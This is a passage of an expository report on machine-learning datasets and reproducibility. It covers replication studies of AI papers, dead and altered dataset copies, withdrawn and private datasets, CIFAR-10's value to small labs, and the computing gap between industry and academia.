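Free access makes a standard dataset easier to keep once it exists. Its users avoid the cost of collecting and labelling pictures, and they can compare their work with years of published scores. An author who tests on ImageNet can copy the published results of twenty earlier methods, while an author who chooses a new dataset has to run those methods again, and readers may suspect that they were run badly. This would favour old datasets even if reviewers had no preference. When reviewers also expect a score on a familiar benchmark,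 switching to another one becomes a risk to the author's career.

Researchers' incentives are easier to change than the convenience of using existing data. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, created a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks so that researchers could earn prestigious publications for making them. Koch and colleagues welcomed the track but doubted that it would do enough, because research communities were already making plenty of datasets that few people used, and the richest institutions were best placed to make more. They recommended substantial funding for people at less wealthy institutions to build high-quality datasets.

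## What open data does for reproducibility

A researcher who copies published scores into a table trusts that others could reproduce them. Open data helps researchers test this, but how much it helps depends on the kind of check they make.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and testing on new data

Suppose a laboratory reports that its new network labels 95% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, two percentage points more than an older network. A second laboratory can download the code, run it on the same images and check whether it also gets 95%. It can also write its own program from the paper's description, then train and test that on CIFAR-10. Or it can test whether the new network beats the old one on other photographs.

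Researchers have no agreed names for these checks. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers on scientific rigour by topic. They call a rerun by another team "reproducibility", a rebuild "replicability", and the use of existing code on new data "adaptability". About 17% of the papers dealt mainly with reruns, 16% with rebuilds and only 4% with adaptability. Many other researchers use "reproducibility" for all three.

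Rerunning an experiment requires the original data as well as the code, so outsiders can't rerun work that uses closed data. But a successful rerun shows only that the data and code produce the published number, and it repeats any mistake in them. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a table on liver disorders in the UCI repository, which lists people's blood test results and how much alcohol they drink. The last column only marks which rows are for training and which are for testing, but the documentation was unclear, and many highly cited papers treated that column as the diagnosis to predict. Rerunning their code would confirm their scores, even though those scores don't measure how well a model diagnoses liver disorders. Because the table is open, an outsider could inspect it and discover the mistake, which would be impossible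 with a company's private data.

For a rebuild, shared data removes one possible cause of disagreement. If the second laboratory's program reached only 91% on photographs of its own, the program or the photographs could be to blame. On CIFAR-10 the pictures and labels are the same for everyone, so the gap must come from the program, its settings or chance. (Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same code can give slightly different scores.)

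Public access to the original images makes it easier to test a claim on new data, though it is not strictly necessary. The images show what a comparable picture looks like, and researchers who built new test sets to check old scores relied on this. The NeurIPS conference made reproducibility research an official track in 2026, and its announcement, *MLRC 2026*, lists studies that extend findings to new datasets separately from reproductions.

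### A replication study of thirty papers

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of the years 2012, 2014 and 2016. They searched the web for the papers' data and code. They dropped eight of the 30 papers because they could not realistically get the data or the hardware, including DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. They spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22, without help from its authors.

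In the study, an experiment counted as reproduced if it gave the same output or a different output that supported the same conclusion. A paper was a partial success if only some of its experiments were reproduced.

| Publicly available | Papers | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

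Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers (86%) for which they had both code and data, and five of the fifteen (33%) for which they had only data. The samples are too small for the standard error formula, but exact binomial 95% confidence intervals run from about 42% to 99.6% for the papers with code and from 12% to 62% for those without. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

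The gap may also have causes other than the code. Researchers who publish their code may be more careful in general, or may work on problems that are easier to repeat. Since all 22 papers had open data, the comparison measures only what code adds to data. The best evidence on what data adds to code is the eight papers that the team could not start reproducing, some for lack of hardware. Counting all eight as failures would lower the overall success rate from 50% to 37%.

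The team finished every experiment for only three of the 22 papers. Time ran out on 12, missing code stopped four, and unclear descriptions stopped three. Vague writing was the most common problem, and 12 papers left it unclear how the method or experiment was implemented.

Problems with data were rarer but more likely to prevent reproduction. Five papers described a dataset that did not match the version online, and another four did not explain how the data was divided into training, validation and test sets. Every attempt to reproduce these papers failed. Badly documented or incomplete code did not prevent success as long as people could read it. The counts are small and one paper could have several problems, so this is only tentative evidence. It does suggest that datasets like CIFAR-10 are convenient for reproduction because they have one official download, with the training and test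 images already separated.

The success rate also depends on who attempts the reproduction and how long they spend on it. Gundersen and colleagues compare their results with an earlier project in which Edward Raff reimplemented the methods of 255 machine learning papers over several years without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5% of the papers overall and about 84% of those whose authors helped. Raff chose papers close to his own software library, so he gained relevant experience. A small team with 40 hours per paper and a wide range of topics should expect to do worse.

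### An estimate for a whole decade

Reproducing papers by hand is too slow to show how the field has changed, so Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Their study, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, shares an author with the replication project. For each empirical paper, the model recorded, among other things, whether the research used an open dataset and whether the paper linked to its code. The model's answers on both points agreed well with labels the team assigned by hand to 160 papers.

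| Share of empirical papers | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | 68% | 91% |
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Estimated to be reproducible | 28% | 64% |

The last row comes from a calculation, and nobody reran a single paper to get it. Coakley and colleagues took the two success rates from the replication study and applied them to every year:

estimated rate = 0.86 × (share with code and data) + 0.33 × (share with data only)

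For 2024 this gives 0.86 × 0.64 + 0.33 × 0.27 = 0.64, and for 2014 it gives 0.86 × 0.11 + 0.33 × 0.57 = 0.28. The estimate treats all papers without open data as impossible to reproduce. It also assumes that 22 famous papers from 2012 to 2016 are representative of tens of thousands of others, most of them more recent. Putting the ends of the two confidence intervals into the formula for 2024 gives a range of about 30% to 80%, though both rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain.

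By the same formula, little of the estimated improvement comes from open data alone, partly because open data was already common in 2014. If the share of papers with both code and data had stayed at 11% while open datasets rose to 91%, the estimate for 2024 would be about 36%, a gain of about 8 points instead of 36. The rest of the gain depends on the spread of open code.

The counts of shared code and data are much more reliable than the estimate, and the upward trend is hard to doubt. Reproducibility checklists at conferences do not seem to have caused it. Coakley and colleagues compared seven documentation practices at five conferences before and after each conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline. Improvement sped up in only 15 of the 35 cases, no more than expected by chance.

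Their method counts a link to code even if the link is dead or the code is incomplete, and there are signs that much of it is. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI system compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Of these, 87 had released code, but only eight had code that the system could find for every result it tried to trace. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies it reported and judged only 1.7% wrong.

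### Direct tests by AI agents

AI agents, which can write and run code on their own, have since made direct tests possible on a larger scale. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) took one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and asked four agents to reproduce it. All the papers used public data, but only some came with code or trained models. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that had both. For papers with code but no trained models, the best rate was 27%. For those with neither, where the agent had to rebuild the method, it was 15%.

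These figures understate what can be reproduced. The team left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and the agents usually stopped with most of their computing time unused. No person attempted the same papers for comparison. But the same agents worked on all three groups and did worst when they had no code, which agrees with the replication study. Salunkhe and colleagues also classified a larger sample of 687 papers from the conference and found that data or other materials were inaccessible for only 5%. At a leading conference, closed data is now a fairly small obstacle to reproducibility compared with other problems.

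Two other projects looked at papers from ICML, another leading conference, in 2026. According to a Chinese news article, Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a group called SAI examined all 168 papers that the conference had selected for talks. It completed 105 reproductions, and confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. The reasons included missing files, broken software and results that did not match, and some papers depended on public models that were no longer online. A full reproduction typically cost about $8,900, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each.

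The other project was a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to try to reproduce 2,226 papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproducible. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a failed attempt to reproduce a paper is weak evidence against it.

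The 51% figure is the most comparable to the 2024 estimate of 64%, because Gundersen and colleagues also counted a paper as partly reproduced when a single experiment was reproduced. It is lower, but the event was short and many of its tests were small. The direct tests do not refute the estimate, but they give no reason to think it is too low.

### Image lists whose links die

A free dataset can still be impossible to obtain in full. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a dataset that lists the web addresses of 5.8 billion images, each with its caption and a few measurements. Users download the images from the sites that host them, so fewer can be obtained as links stop working.

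Dead and changed links have already weakened research. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, learned from LAION-5B. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) tested methods for telling whether a given picture was among the generator's training images. Such tests need pictures that were definitely in the training set. About 10% of the links tried were dead, and a live link might have led to a different picture, so the researchers could not guarantee that every supposed training image was one. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a security risk in which someone deliberately replaces the pictures at these addresses to corrupt models that others train later.

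DataComp, a later collection of links and captions, has the same problem. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of DataComp's full pool of links, took 1,000 addresses whose images failed to download and searched for them in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The study found records for 21.3%, most from before 2022, so those pictures had probably been online once. The other failures are harder to explain, though some may come from websites that block automated downloads. Whatever the cause, anyone trying to repeat an experiment will be missing the images that fail to download.

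If images disappeared from a dataset at random, a model trained on the rest might score about as well as the original. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* compares 1,000 images that failed to download with 1,000 that succeeded. The missing images tended to be slightly larger, contain more faces and match their captions better. These differences are small, which suggests that dead links hinder exact repetition more than they affect the broad conclusions drawn from such data.

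Some users replace images whose links have died, but this creates a new version of the dataset. Incidents1M, a collection of disaster and accident photographs, was released only as links because of copyright and the cost of distributing so many files. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that collected exactly 100,000 of its images by replacing every dead link with another from the dataset's list.

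Storing the pictures is the obvious remedy, and it is easiest when nobody owns the copyright. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) presents a dataset of this kind. Its makers keep copies of the images, and if one must be removed, they replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million public-domain pictures. The official version then changes in the same way for everyone. The selection is narrower, however, because most photographs on the web are under copyright.

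### Altered copies

Copies protect a dataset against dead links and failing servers, as the second server for MNIST did, but only if they are exact. After the iris table from the UCI repository had been in use for years, researchers discovered that several versions were in circulation, with different measurements for a few flowers. Longjohn and colleagues give examples in which the 35th, 38th or 90th flower is wrong. Because the table has only 150 flowers, a single changed prediction moves accuracy by two-thirds of a percentage point, so scores from different papers are not necessarily comparable.

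Copies multiply quickly on websites where anyone can upload data. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024), in *Copycats*, searched Kaggle and Hugging Face for versions of the ISIC datasets, which contain photographs of skin lesions for training models to recognise melanoma. In May 2024 they found 27 on Hugging Face and 640 on Kaggle. The originals take up 38 gigabytes, and the Kaggle copies took up 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times as much. Some users had cropped the pictures or added information to them. Several versions with around 13,000 downloads did not name the source or the licence. Another dataset, with "lung" in its title, contained images of hearts.

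A copy of a medical image dataset that omits patient IDs can lead to inflated model scores. One patient may have several photographs, and a careful researcher puts all of them in either the training set or the test set. Without the IDs, the next user may split the photographs at random and put the same patient in both, so the model can do well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. The ISIC collections add to the risk because editions from different years overlap. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues counted copies but not the papers based on them, so the number of inflated scores is unknown.

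Version numbers would prevent much of this confusion. Longjohn and colleagues recommend that a repository assign a new one whenever a file changes, along with a note of what changed and a permanent identifier that papers can cite. But corrections help only if people adopt them. A researcher traced errors in the description of a popular German credit dataset and published a corrected version in 2019, but the 1994 original is still widely used.

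### Withdrawn datasets

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had good reason to withdraw it in 2020. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had shown that it contained offensive pictures and used racist and misogynistic slurs as labels. The creators asked other researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. Published results that relied on the full collection are still in the literature, but nobody can now repeat them, or build further test sets from its pictures, without going against that request. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are relabelled subsets, remain available.

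Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, its large collection of photographs of well-known people, in 2019 amid criticism that it had gathered faces without consent. Longjohn and colleagues cite a review of six prominent withdrawals in which the makers of three datasets, including this one, gave no reason. Without a reason or instructions, researchers may not know whether they can keep using their copies. Other groups had already made cleaned-up versions of MS-Celeb-1M, which continued to circulate, and withdrawn datasets in general keep appearing in peer-reviewed papers. Results based on these datasets can still be reproduced, but only because copies remain in circulation, so the withdrawal did little for the people in the photographs.

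The organisation LAION took its LAION-5B dataset offline in December 2023, after researchers at Stanford University found that it included links to child sexual abuse material. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child protection organisations. For those eight months, researchers had no official source for the dataset behind Stable Diffusion and many other models. People could still run the models but could not properly examine their training data. Removing so few links from more than five billion can hardly affect a model's accuracy, and ordinary dead links are a far greater obstacle to repeating the old experiments.

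For datasets like these, Longjohn and colleagues suggest a permanent page that explains the withdrawal and preserves the description of the data for later readers. The Papers With Code page for 80 Million Tiny Images carried such a warning. A page like this cannot make results that relied on the withdrawn data repeatable.

### Results from private data

Some influential results in image recognition depend on data that was never public. Google's JFT-300M contains about 300 million images with automatically generated labels, and only the company's researchers and their partners have been able to use it. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, an image model built on a network design first developed for language. One large version reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet after initial training on JFT-300M, and 85.3% after initial training on the full public ImageNet collection.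 Of the two, Google released only the model trained on public data, so outsiders could check only the lower score.

In 2021, Google researchers reported that, with improved training methods, Vision Transformers trained on the public ImageNet collection matched or beat earlier ones trained on the private JFT-300M collection. Some of the private data's apparent advantage had therefore come from how the networks were trained.

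OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, is the more closely studied case. It uses two networks, one for pictures and one for text, which learn to give a picture and its caption matching numerical descriptions. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a husky" and picks the closest. It can therefore be tested on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels. OpenAI published the finished model and code to run it, but not the 400 million captioned pictures it was trained on. As a result, outside researchers could rerun the ImageNet test but could not repeat the original training.

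LAION set out to supply an open substitute, and a group of volunteers and academics wrote OpenCLIP, a public program for training such models. Their results are easiest to compare for one network design, ViT-L/14. OpenAI's version scores 75.5% on ImageNet. The same design scored just under 73% when trained on LAION-400M, an open dataset as large as OpenAI's. It reached just over 75% with the two billion English pairs in LAION-5B, but the training run was about two and a half times as long. In the later DataComp competition, researchers kept the training procedure fixed and competed to select the best data from a pool of 12.8 billion links. In 2023 its organisers reported 79.2% with the same design and the same amount of computation as OpenAI, nearly four points above OpenAI's score.

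These attempts depended on the model they tried to match. LAION used CLIP to keep only pictures whose captions fitted them well enough, as *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) notes. DataComp's best selection also relied on CLIP, and it favoured pictures that resembled ImageNet's training images, which probably helped on the ImageNet test. In 2023, researchers at Meta avoided the dependence on CLIP by following OpenAI's brief description of how it had collected its data, without using any CLIP model as a filter. With 400 million pairs and a smaller network, they reached 70.8%, compared with 68.3% for OpenAI's model of the same size.

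These projects confirm CLIP's main claim, that models can learn to recognise objects from web captions without hand-made labels. Because they used new data, they are in one respect a stronger test of that claim than a rerun on the original data. They cannot show which images OpenAI trained on, or whether those included any of the test images.

By 2025 companies had moved on to larger private collections. Google trained SigLIP 2, released that February, on about ten billion images that outsiders cannot obtain, and its larger versions score higher on ImageNet than DataComp's 2023 model. Open projects have caught up before, but they are gradually losing the data behind their results. DataComp's published models still work, but a lab that tried to retrain them from the links would be missing the images that have since disappeared.

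## What free datasets gave small labs, and what they did not

Getting the pictures was often the obstacle with older, smaller datasets. A small lab, meaning a research group with little money, computing power or staff, could hardly have gathered and labelled a million photographs in 2009. A free download solved that problem, but the lab still had to pay for everything else. Retraining a model like CLIP takes more computing power than most university groups have, so they could not do it even with a perfect copy of its data.

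### Costs that a free dataset removes

Labelling is the easiest of these costs to estimate. The full ImageNet collection has about 14.2 million images, and its makers found that perhaps one in ten search engine results showed the right thing. At that rate, workers would have to check roughly 142 million candidates, which means 284 million judgements if each image is checked twice. At one second per judgement and $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage set in 2009, labelling would cost about $570,000. With five judgements per image at three seconds each, it would cost $4.3 million. Under the same assumptions, labelling the 1.43 million images in the competition subset would cost $58,000 to $430,000.

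The image counts come from the project, but the speeds and the wage are assumptions. The totals also leave out Amazon's fees, the software and the researchers' own time. They are still large for a university group. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) prices a machine with eight A100s, which are data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), at just under $200,000. Labelling the competition subset could have cost more than twice as much.

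Many small labs could have paid to label the images in CIFAR-10 themselves. If one candidate image in ten was right, the dataset's 60,000 images required about 600,000 candidates. Checking each one twice, at three seconds a check, would take 1,000 hours and cost about $7,000. But the labs could not have bought the scores that other researchers had already published on the same images, and those scores make a new result easy to interpret.

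Those scores also save computing time. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that training one large Vision Transformer from scratch takes 14 days on four A100s. A lab that had to retrain 20 models of that size for comparison would need those four GPUs for about nine months.

Free datasets also save labs licence fees, but they can still come with legal restrictions. ImageNet's terms prohibit commercial use, so a university group that trains on it for a paper may have to find other data if it starts a company.

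### CIFAR-10 as a test bed

Souza and colleagues studied what the free dataset CIFAR-10 did for its users. They interviewed seven people in the second half of 2022, surveyed researchers who had published work with the dataset, and analysed citations to 28,393 papers. One of the three researchers, Aldo Geuna, is a fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which helped fund the study.

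Five of the seven interviewees had links to the institute, among them Rob Fergus, Yann LeCun and the Montreal neural network researcher Yoshua Bengio. The other two were doctoral students in Turin. Fergus, LeCun and Bengio all described a gap between MNIST, which was too easy, and ImageNet, which was hard to handle with the computers of the time. CIFAR-10 contains photographs, but it has as many categories as MNIST and almost as many images. Bengio said this let his group keep using the kinds of network it had built for digits. CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many examples of each category as CIFAR-10, and fewer researchers adopted it.

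CIFAR-10's small size mattered most for trial and error. A researcher with an idea for a new layer can train a network with and without it on CIFAR-10, compare the scores, and move to ImageNet only if the idea looks promising. ImageNet's competition set has about 26 times as many training images, each with well over a hundred times as many pixels, so one pass through the full-size images involves roughly 3,500 times as much data.

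According to Bengio, AlexNet came about because researchers working with CIFAR-10 "discovered architecture tricks" for training deeper networks, which Krizhevsky then applied to ImageNet. Fergus was not sure that AlexNet would have happened without CIFAR-10, because starting with ImageNet would have been very difficult for Krizhevsky and Sutskever.

Both men were recalling their own circle's success a decade earlier, and Souza and colleagues could not interview Krizhevsky, Hinton or Nair. Their account is still plausible, since Krizhevsky worked on both the dataset and the network. It does not show that CIFAR-10 was indispensable, because another small set of photographs might have worked as well. Krizhevsky also reportedly spent about a year tuning his network on ImageNet itself, so testing on CIFAR-10 saved him only part of the work.

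### What users say about CIFAR-10

For the survey, Souza and colleagues identified 6,060 papers that mentioned CIFAR-10 and found working corresponding-author email addresses for 3,033 of them. They sent four requests between September 2022 and February 2023, and 295 people completed the questionnaire. The article gives the response rate as 9.4% in the main text and as 9.7%, which matches these counts, in an appendix.

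About 90% of respondents said availability was a very or extremely important reason for choosing CIFAR-10, and about 90% said the same of comparability with other work. Fewer said so of label quality (72%) or the number of images (66%). Most respondents (76%) also called the dataset very or extremely important for deep learning.

These answers come from people who had already published with CIFAR-10, so they were likely to think well of it. The sample did not include researchers who tried it and gave up, or who never had the hardware to begin. The team found its respondents through papers from 2016 or later, at least four years after AlexNet, so many may have known the early years only second-hand. The ratings of specific features are more useful than the general praise. They suggest that users valued being able to get the data and compare results even more than the images.

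The clearest benefit was in teaching. Of the 295 respondents, 193 (65%) first came across CIFAR-10 as students, and most of those in universities use it in their own courses. Fergus said, more or less, that every student can run CIFAR-10 on their laptop. A new doctoral student who has already trained networks on it can start research sooner, which helps a group that cannot afford to hire experienced engineers. Companies also benefit, because they hire many of the same students.

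### What the citation figures can show

Souza and colleagues then took papers published from 2010 to 2022 that named at least one of 252 labelled datasets in the title, abstract or keywords. They counted each paper's citations in other scientific work and in patents, as rough measures of its scientific and technological influence. About 4% of the papers named only CIFAR-10, and another 11% named it along with other datasets.

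Citation counts are whole numbers, with many zeros and a few very high values. A Poisson regression is a standard way to analyse counts like these. It starts from a typical number of citations and multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic of a paper. In simplified form, the model is

expected citations = exp(β₁ × only CIFAR-10 + β₂ × CIFAR-10 with others + other characteristics)

The variable "only CIFAR-10" is 1 for a paper that names CIFAR-10 and no other dataset, and 0 otherwise. Changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the expected count by e^β₁. For patent citations, the estimate of β₁ is 0.418, and e^0.418 is about 1.52, so papers that used only CIFAR-10 drew about 52% more patent citations than similar papers that did not mention it. The comparison controls for the year, the scientific field, the type of publication, the numbers of authors, references and datasets, and the share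 of authors who worked for companies, among other things.

The average paper had only 0.16 patent citations, so the 52% increase is roughly from 16 to 24 citations per hundred papers. The estimate is also imprecise, since the standard error of β₁ is 0.169, which gives a 95% range for the increase of 9% to 112%.

| Difference from papers that did not name CIFAR-10 | Published 2010–2022 | Published 2010–2014 | Published 2015–2022 |
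|---|---|---|---|
| Patent citations, only CIFAR-10 | +52% | +100% | +44%* |
| Patent citations, CIFAR-10 with others | −5%* | +40%* | −2%* |
| Scientific citations, only CIFAR-10 | −3%* | +64% | −5%* |
| Scientific citations, CIFAR-10 with others | −25%* | +182% | −29% |

*\* Not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.*

The advantage in scientific citations appears only among papers from 2010 to 2014, a subsample of just 1,734. By contrast, papers that used ImageNet drew 47% more scientific citations over the whole period, but only 25% more patent citations, than papers that used neither dataset. Souza and colleagues suggest that industrial researchers care more about speed and cost than about scientific novelty, and so kept using the small dataset after scientists had moved on. This explanation is consistent with the citation figures, but they are not a test of it.

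They also can't show that CIFAR-10 caused the extra citations, because researchers choose their datasets. Suppose an engineer invents a way to shrink neural networks so that they run on phones. She might test it on CIFAR-10 because the experiments are quick, and phone makers might cite her paper in their patents because the method is useful. Her paper would add to CIFAR-10's apparent advantage even if the choice of dataset had no effect on how often the paper was cited. The model can adjust for the number of authors, but it has no measure of how commercially valuable an idea is.

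The result also depends on choices in the analysis. When Souza and colleagues put all papers that mentioned CIFAR-10 into one group, the difference in patent citations was no longer statistically significant. They left out 23 papers with exceptionally many citations, so the estimates describe ordinary papers and exclude some of the field's main breakthroughs. They call the study primarily descriptive. It does not record how much money or hardware the researchers had, which limits what it can show about small labs.

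### How much computing CIFAR-10 needs

A dataset helps small labs only if they have the computing power to train on it, and the study contradicts itself on how long training takes. One of its tables estimates that a research laptop would take 230 days to train a model to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is about human level. The text puts the time at about ten seconds, citing Jordan (2024), *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*.

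Jordan's experiments support the short time. He repeatedly trained a small network on one A100 and reached an average accuracy of 94% in 3.83 seconds, or 3.29 seconds after a one-off preparation step. Each run took 3.6 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations. The figure assumed in the table is 10²¹, nearly three million times as high. According to an appendix to the study, Jordan's method needs "3.6 times fewer" operations than the best CIFAR-10 model, which looks like a misreading of his 3.6 × 10¹⁴.

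The ten-second figure can be checked against the table's own laptop, which would perform 10²¹ operations in 230 days, or about 5 × 10¹³ a second. At that rate, Jordan's training run would take seven seconds. Real programs do not reach a processor's full speed, however. Jordan's used about 30% of the A100's rated speed, and a laptop running at the same percentage would need about 24 seconds. The task should therefore take well under a minute on a laptop with a powerful graphics processor, not 230 days. The same table estimates that the best supercomputer would need more than three years to reach human-level accuracy on ImageNet, and that figure is suspect too.

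Jordan's recipe builds on years of work by people competing to train faster, so a beginner will probably wait longer. He puts the training time for a standard network at five minutes. In 2011 the best method reached 80.5% accuracy and used 26 times as many operations as his. The improvement since then, at least up to 94%, came from better methods and required no more computing.

Fast training also makes careful experiments practical. Jordan considers a change that raises average accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. Chance differences between runs are much larger than that, so a researcher would need about 133 runs to confirm the improvement. Those runs take 11 hours with the standard network and about seven minutes with Jordan's method. Some studies still require a lot of computing time, even on CIFAR-10. Jordan cites one that trained three million networks, which would take a single A100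 more than three years at about 34 seconds per network.

### Costs that remain

Most current research uses models far larger than Jordan's. In 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long academic hardware would take to train several well-known models from scratch. They timed a few training steps for each combination of model and GPUs, then scaled those times up to a full run. One of the models was Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, which its developers had trained for three days on 64 GPUs.

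| Hardware | Approximate price in 2024 | Time to train Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Two RTX 3090s (desktop GPUs) | $4,000 | 109 days |
| Four A100s | $85,000 | 18 days |
| Two H100s (newer data-centre GPUs) | $60,000 | 16 days |
| Four H100s | $130,000 | 8 days |

The researchers had to search through many combinations of memory-saving techniques to get these times. With default settings, the four A100s would have needed 41 days. It is encouraging that a group with $4,000 can train the model at all. But if that group finds a mistake at the end, it has lost more than three months, while a group with four H100s has lost eight days.

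Storage costs rise with the size of the dataset. CIFAR-10 fits on a memory stick. Storage becomes a serious expense with web collections such as LAION-5B, whose 5.8 billion images would take up 290 terabytes at an assumed 50 kilobytes each.

Staff may be the hardest cost to reduce. A lab needs people who can write the training code, keep the machines running and notice when a result looks wrong, and universities compete with companies to hire them. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of how industry has changed AI research, cites an estimate that 70% of new doctoral graduates go directly into industry. Free data does not raise university salaries, though a widely taught dataset makes it easier to train new students.

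### The compute divide

The gap in computing power between companies and universities, which researchers call the "compute divide", is very large at the top of the field. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an estimate that academic institutions' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. It also puts the hardware cost of Colossus, a supercomputer owned by the company xAI, at $7 billion, compared with $600 million each for the most expensive government machines. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

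*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

Ordinary academics use much more modest hardware. In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in several countries. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. The team recruited through social media, academic chat groups and word of mouth, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. But a larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found a similar number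 of GPUs. It examined 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks, and the median paper used four GPUs.

Academics wrote most of the papers in this research despite having so little hardware. Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 papers with a senior author in academia and 1,425 with one in industry, including some rejected and withdrawn papers. But only about 13% of the papers dealt with the initial training of models, which used significantly more GPUs than other work. Most studied or adapted existing models, and the most popular was Llama, a family of models that Meta lets others download. The study's data on hardware are weak because only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs used. When the team asked authors directly, nearly half reported more than their papers had disclosed.

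More computing power also adds less to a paper's influence than the size of the gap suggests. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. For papers that gave enough detail, they calculated computing capability by multiplying the number of GPUs by the speed of each. Among papers from 2020 to 2023, the fifth with the most capability had 84–90% of the total each year but only 27–32% of the citations. After allowing for year, topic and other factors, they estimated that papers with ten times the capability ranked 3.5 points higher for citations on a 100-point scale.

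This is good evidence that a lab with a few GPUs can still do work that others value, but weaker evidence of what the lab had to give up. Both studies rely mainly on published papers, so they miss experiments that researchers abandoned or never proposed because they lacked the hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues describe one consequence of this shortage. Researchers at first credited much of CLIP's success to the particular way it learned to match pictures with captions, and about three years passed before more controlled experiments showed that this was exaggerated. They argue that academic groups are well suited to such checks but often cannot afford the training runs.

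Universities' resources also differ greatly. Allen and Taufer analysed 146 of the most research-intensive US universities. In states that qualify for a federal programme to build research capacity, the median university spent $6.1 million on computing research in the 2024 financial year, compared with $14.9 million in other states. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the whole institution had four desktop GPUs, all in one computer. The team also confirmed that a Swiss initiative would soon provide 10,000 H100 GPUs for all the country's universities.

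Shared public computers are the most direct remedy, though stronger universities tend to use them most. The National AI Research Resource, a US pilot programme, supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the government awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. On older shared systems, researchers at the most research-intensive universities were about 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer point out that applying for grants also takes staff and time. A lecturer with a heavy teaching load and no administrative help may never apply.

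### Researchers in poorer countries

Free datasets should help most where research money is scarcest. A student in Nairobi can download the same CIFAR-10 as a student in Toronto and train on it with a good laptop. However, none of the studies described here measured how many researchers in poorer countries entered the field this way, and most respondents to Souza and colleagues' survey were in China and the United States.

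A little more evidence suggests that such researchers lack computing power. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review of the risks of language models, cites an estimate that Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI computing power, and says that researchers there depend on occasional educational credits from outside. The estimate is second-hand, covers a whole continent, and measures computing power rather than how many people can use it. A respondent from Oman told Khandelwal and colleagues that "finding GPUs in the Middle East is challenging", but this is one person's experience in a fairly rich country.

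Hao and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a country's income per person and its number of funded papers on foundation models. China publishes far more than many richer countries, which Hao and colleagues attribute to institutional support and policy. The comparison is rough because only about 15% of the papers named a funder and its country. Still, it suggests that a country can build research capacity without first becoming rich, if its government pays for machines and people as well as using free data.

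### Who gains most from openness

Labs need more than data, so some critics argue that openness mainly helps those who already have the other resources. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made the best-known version of this argument in *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper about AI systems that companies describe as open. They accept that outsiders can inspect and reuse free software, data and models. But they argue that a few large companies can profit most from whatever becomes free, because they control the computing power needed to build and run AI at scale.

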